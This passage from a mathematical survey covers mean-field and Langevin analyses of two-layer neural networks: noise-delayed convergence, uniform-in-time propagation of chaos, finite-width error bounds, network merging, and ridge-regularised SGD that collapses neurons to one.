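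Noise can also delay convergence. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, so random motion pulls a neuron's alignment back towards zero, at speed $\kappa(d-1)\alpha$. For $h_4$ and a typical start, this exceeds the teacher's pull of $4\alpha^3$ once $\kappa$ is above about $4/d^2$. The neuron then escapes the equator only through a chance fluctuation, and by a rough calculation the waiting time grows like $\exp(d^2\kappa/16)$. In 10,000 dimensions at $\kappa=10^{-5}$, the exponent is about 62. The stationary distribution is still centred on the teacher, but neurons would take far longer than any practical training run to reach it. Without noise, a typical neuron in the same dimension escapes after 1,250 time units.

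### Finite networks with noise

With noisy training, a finite network can stay close to the mean-field limit for all time. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Ren and Wang, 2022) proved this for convex objectives under a log-Sobolev inequality. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to noisy gradient descent with momentum. Errors do not build up as they do in the Grönwall bound, because the dynamics keep contracting towards a single stationary distribution.

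In these first results, the part of the error due to finite width was of order $\kappa/(cm)$. Since $c$ can be exponentially small in $1/\kappa$, the required width could be exponentially large. *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (Nitanda, 2024) removed $c$ from the error that remains at stationarity. Nitanda and colleagues then obtained an error of order $1/m$ during training as well, and faster convergence than the 2024 approach gave.

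If neuron outputs are at most $B$ in size and the loss has curvature at most $\ell$, the objective per neuron with $m$ neurons ends up within $2\ell B^2/m$ of the infinite-width optimum. The paper gives the constant as $\ell B^2/2$, but replacing one neuron can change the output by up to $2B/m$, which makes the constant four times larger. With $B=\ell=1$, 200 neurons are enough for a gap of 0.01 at any temperature. According to the paper, this result removes the need for exponentially many neurons in an earlier guarantee for learning parity functions.

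The training time still contains $c$. Glasgow and colleagues object to the whole approach because the log-Sobolev assumption moves the exponential factor from the width to the running time. They want both the width and the time to be polynomial, so the improved bounds do not help them unless the problem has a much better constant than the general formula gives. Tsipory and colleagues avoid the log-Sobolev inequality, and the decay rate in their bound on the training loss does not depend on the temperature.

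Nitanda and colleagues put the near independence of neurons to practical use by merging several networks trained in parallel into one wider network. They prove that merging reduces the approximation error, and they confirmed this on synthetic data. Merging LoRA parameters (small trained add-ons to language models) also improved predictions, although the theory does not cover this case.

*Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (Arnese and Lacker, 2026) proves the optimal rate at which a fixed number of neurons becomes independent as the network widens. The bound is uniform in time when the objective is strongly convex along paths that transport mass. Two-layer networks generally lack this property, as the example of the swapped neurons $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ showed.

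Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, study the final approach to the stationary distribution. They replace the log-Sobolev inequality with the weaker Poincaré inequality,

$$c_P\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho_\infty}(g)\le\int\|\nabla g\|^2\,d\rho_\infty\quad\text{for every smooth }g,$$

and prove local exponential convergence at a rate of at least $2\kappa c_P$. Only the stationary distribution has to satisfy the inequality. The Poincaré constant is never smaller than the log-Sobolev constant, and no better general rate is possible, because neurons that do not interact converge at exactly this rate.

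If the stationary distribution has a single Gaussian peak of variance $\kappa/h$, then $c_P=h/\kappa$ and the rate is $2h$, which does not become exponentially small at low temperature. If it has several peaks separated by barriers, $c_P$ is exponentially small at low temperature. The result applies only when the initial distribution is close to the stationary one in $\chi^2$-divergence, which is infinite for any finite set of neurons, so it describes the infinite-width flow and does not give the width a finite network needs.

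### Strong ridge regularisation

A strong enough ridge penalty gives uniform control without added noise. Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026), in *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, analyse stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, with penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ per neuron. Their main condition is

$$\lambda>\lambda_*=(A+B)\,\ell+M^2,$$

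where $A$ bounds the labels, $B$ the neuron outputs, $M$ the gradient of a neuron's output and $\ell$ the rate at which that gradient changes with the weights. The penalty then outweighs both the curvature of the loss and the interaction between neurons. Two networks trained on the same examples get closer at every step, so errors cannot build up.

For a sufficiently wide network of $m$ neurons and any fixed input, the output at any given time is within order $1/\sqrt m$ of the mean-field output with high probability, and the constant in this bound does not grow with time. The Wasserstein distance between the finite-network and mean-field neuron distributions shrinks more slowly, at rate $m^{-1/D}$, when each neuron has $D>2$ parameters. The main theorem assumes bounded activations, but an extension covers activations that grow linearly, such as ReLU.

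The condition is very restrictive, however. With all four bounds equal to 1, $\lambda$ must exceed 3. It also forces all neurons together. In the mean-field limit, two neurons $w$ and $w'$ feel the same error, which is at most $A+B$, so with learning rate 1

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w-w'\|\le-\big(\lambda-(A+B)\ell\big)\|w-w'\|\le-M^2\|w-w'\|.$$

In this regime, the distance between any two neurons shrinks exponentially, so the limiting distribution is a single atom, wherever the teachers are. The network in the limit computes the same function as a single neuron, so it cannot learn several distinct teachers at any width.
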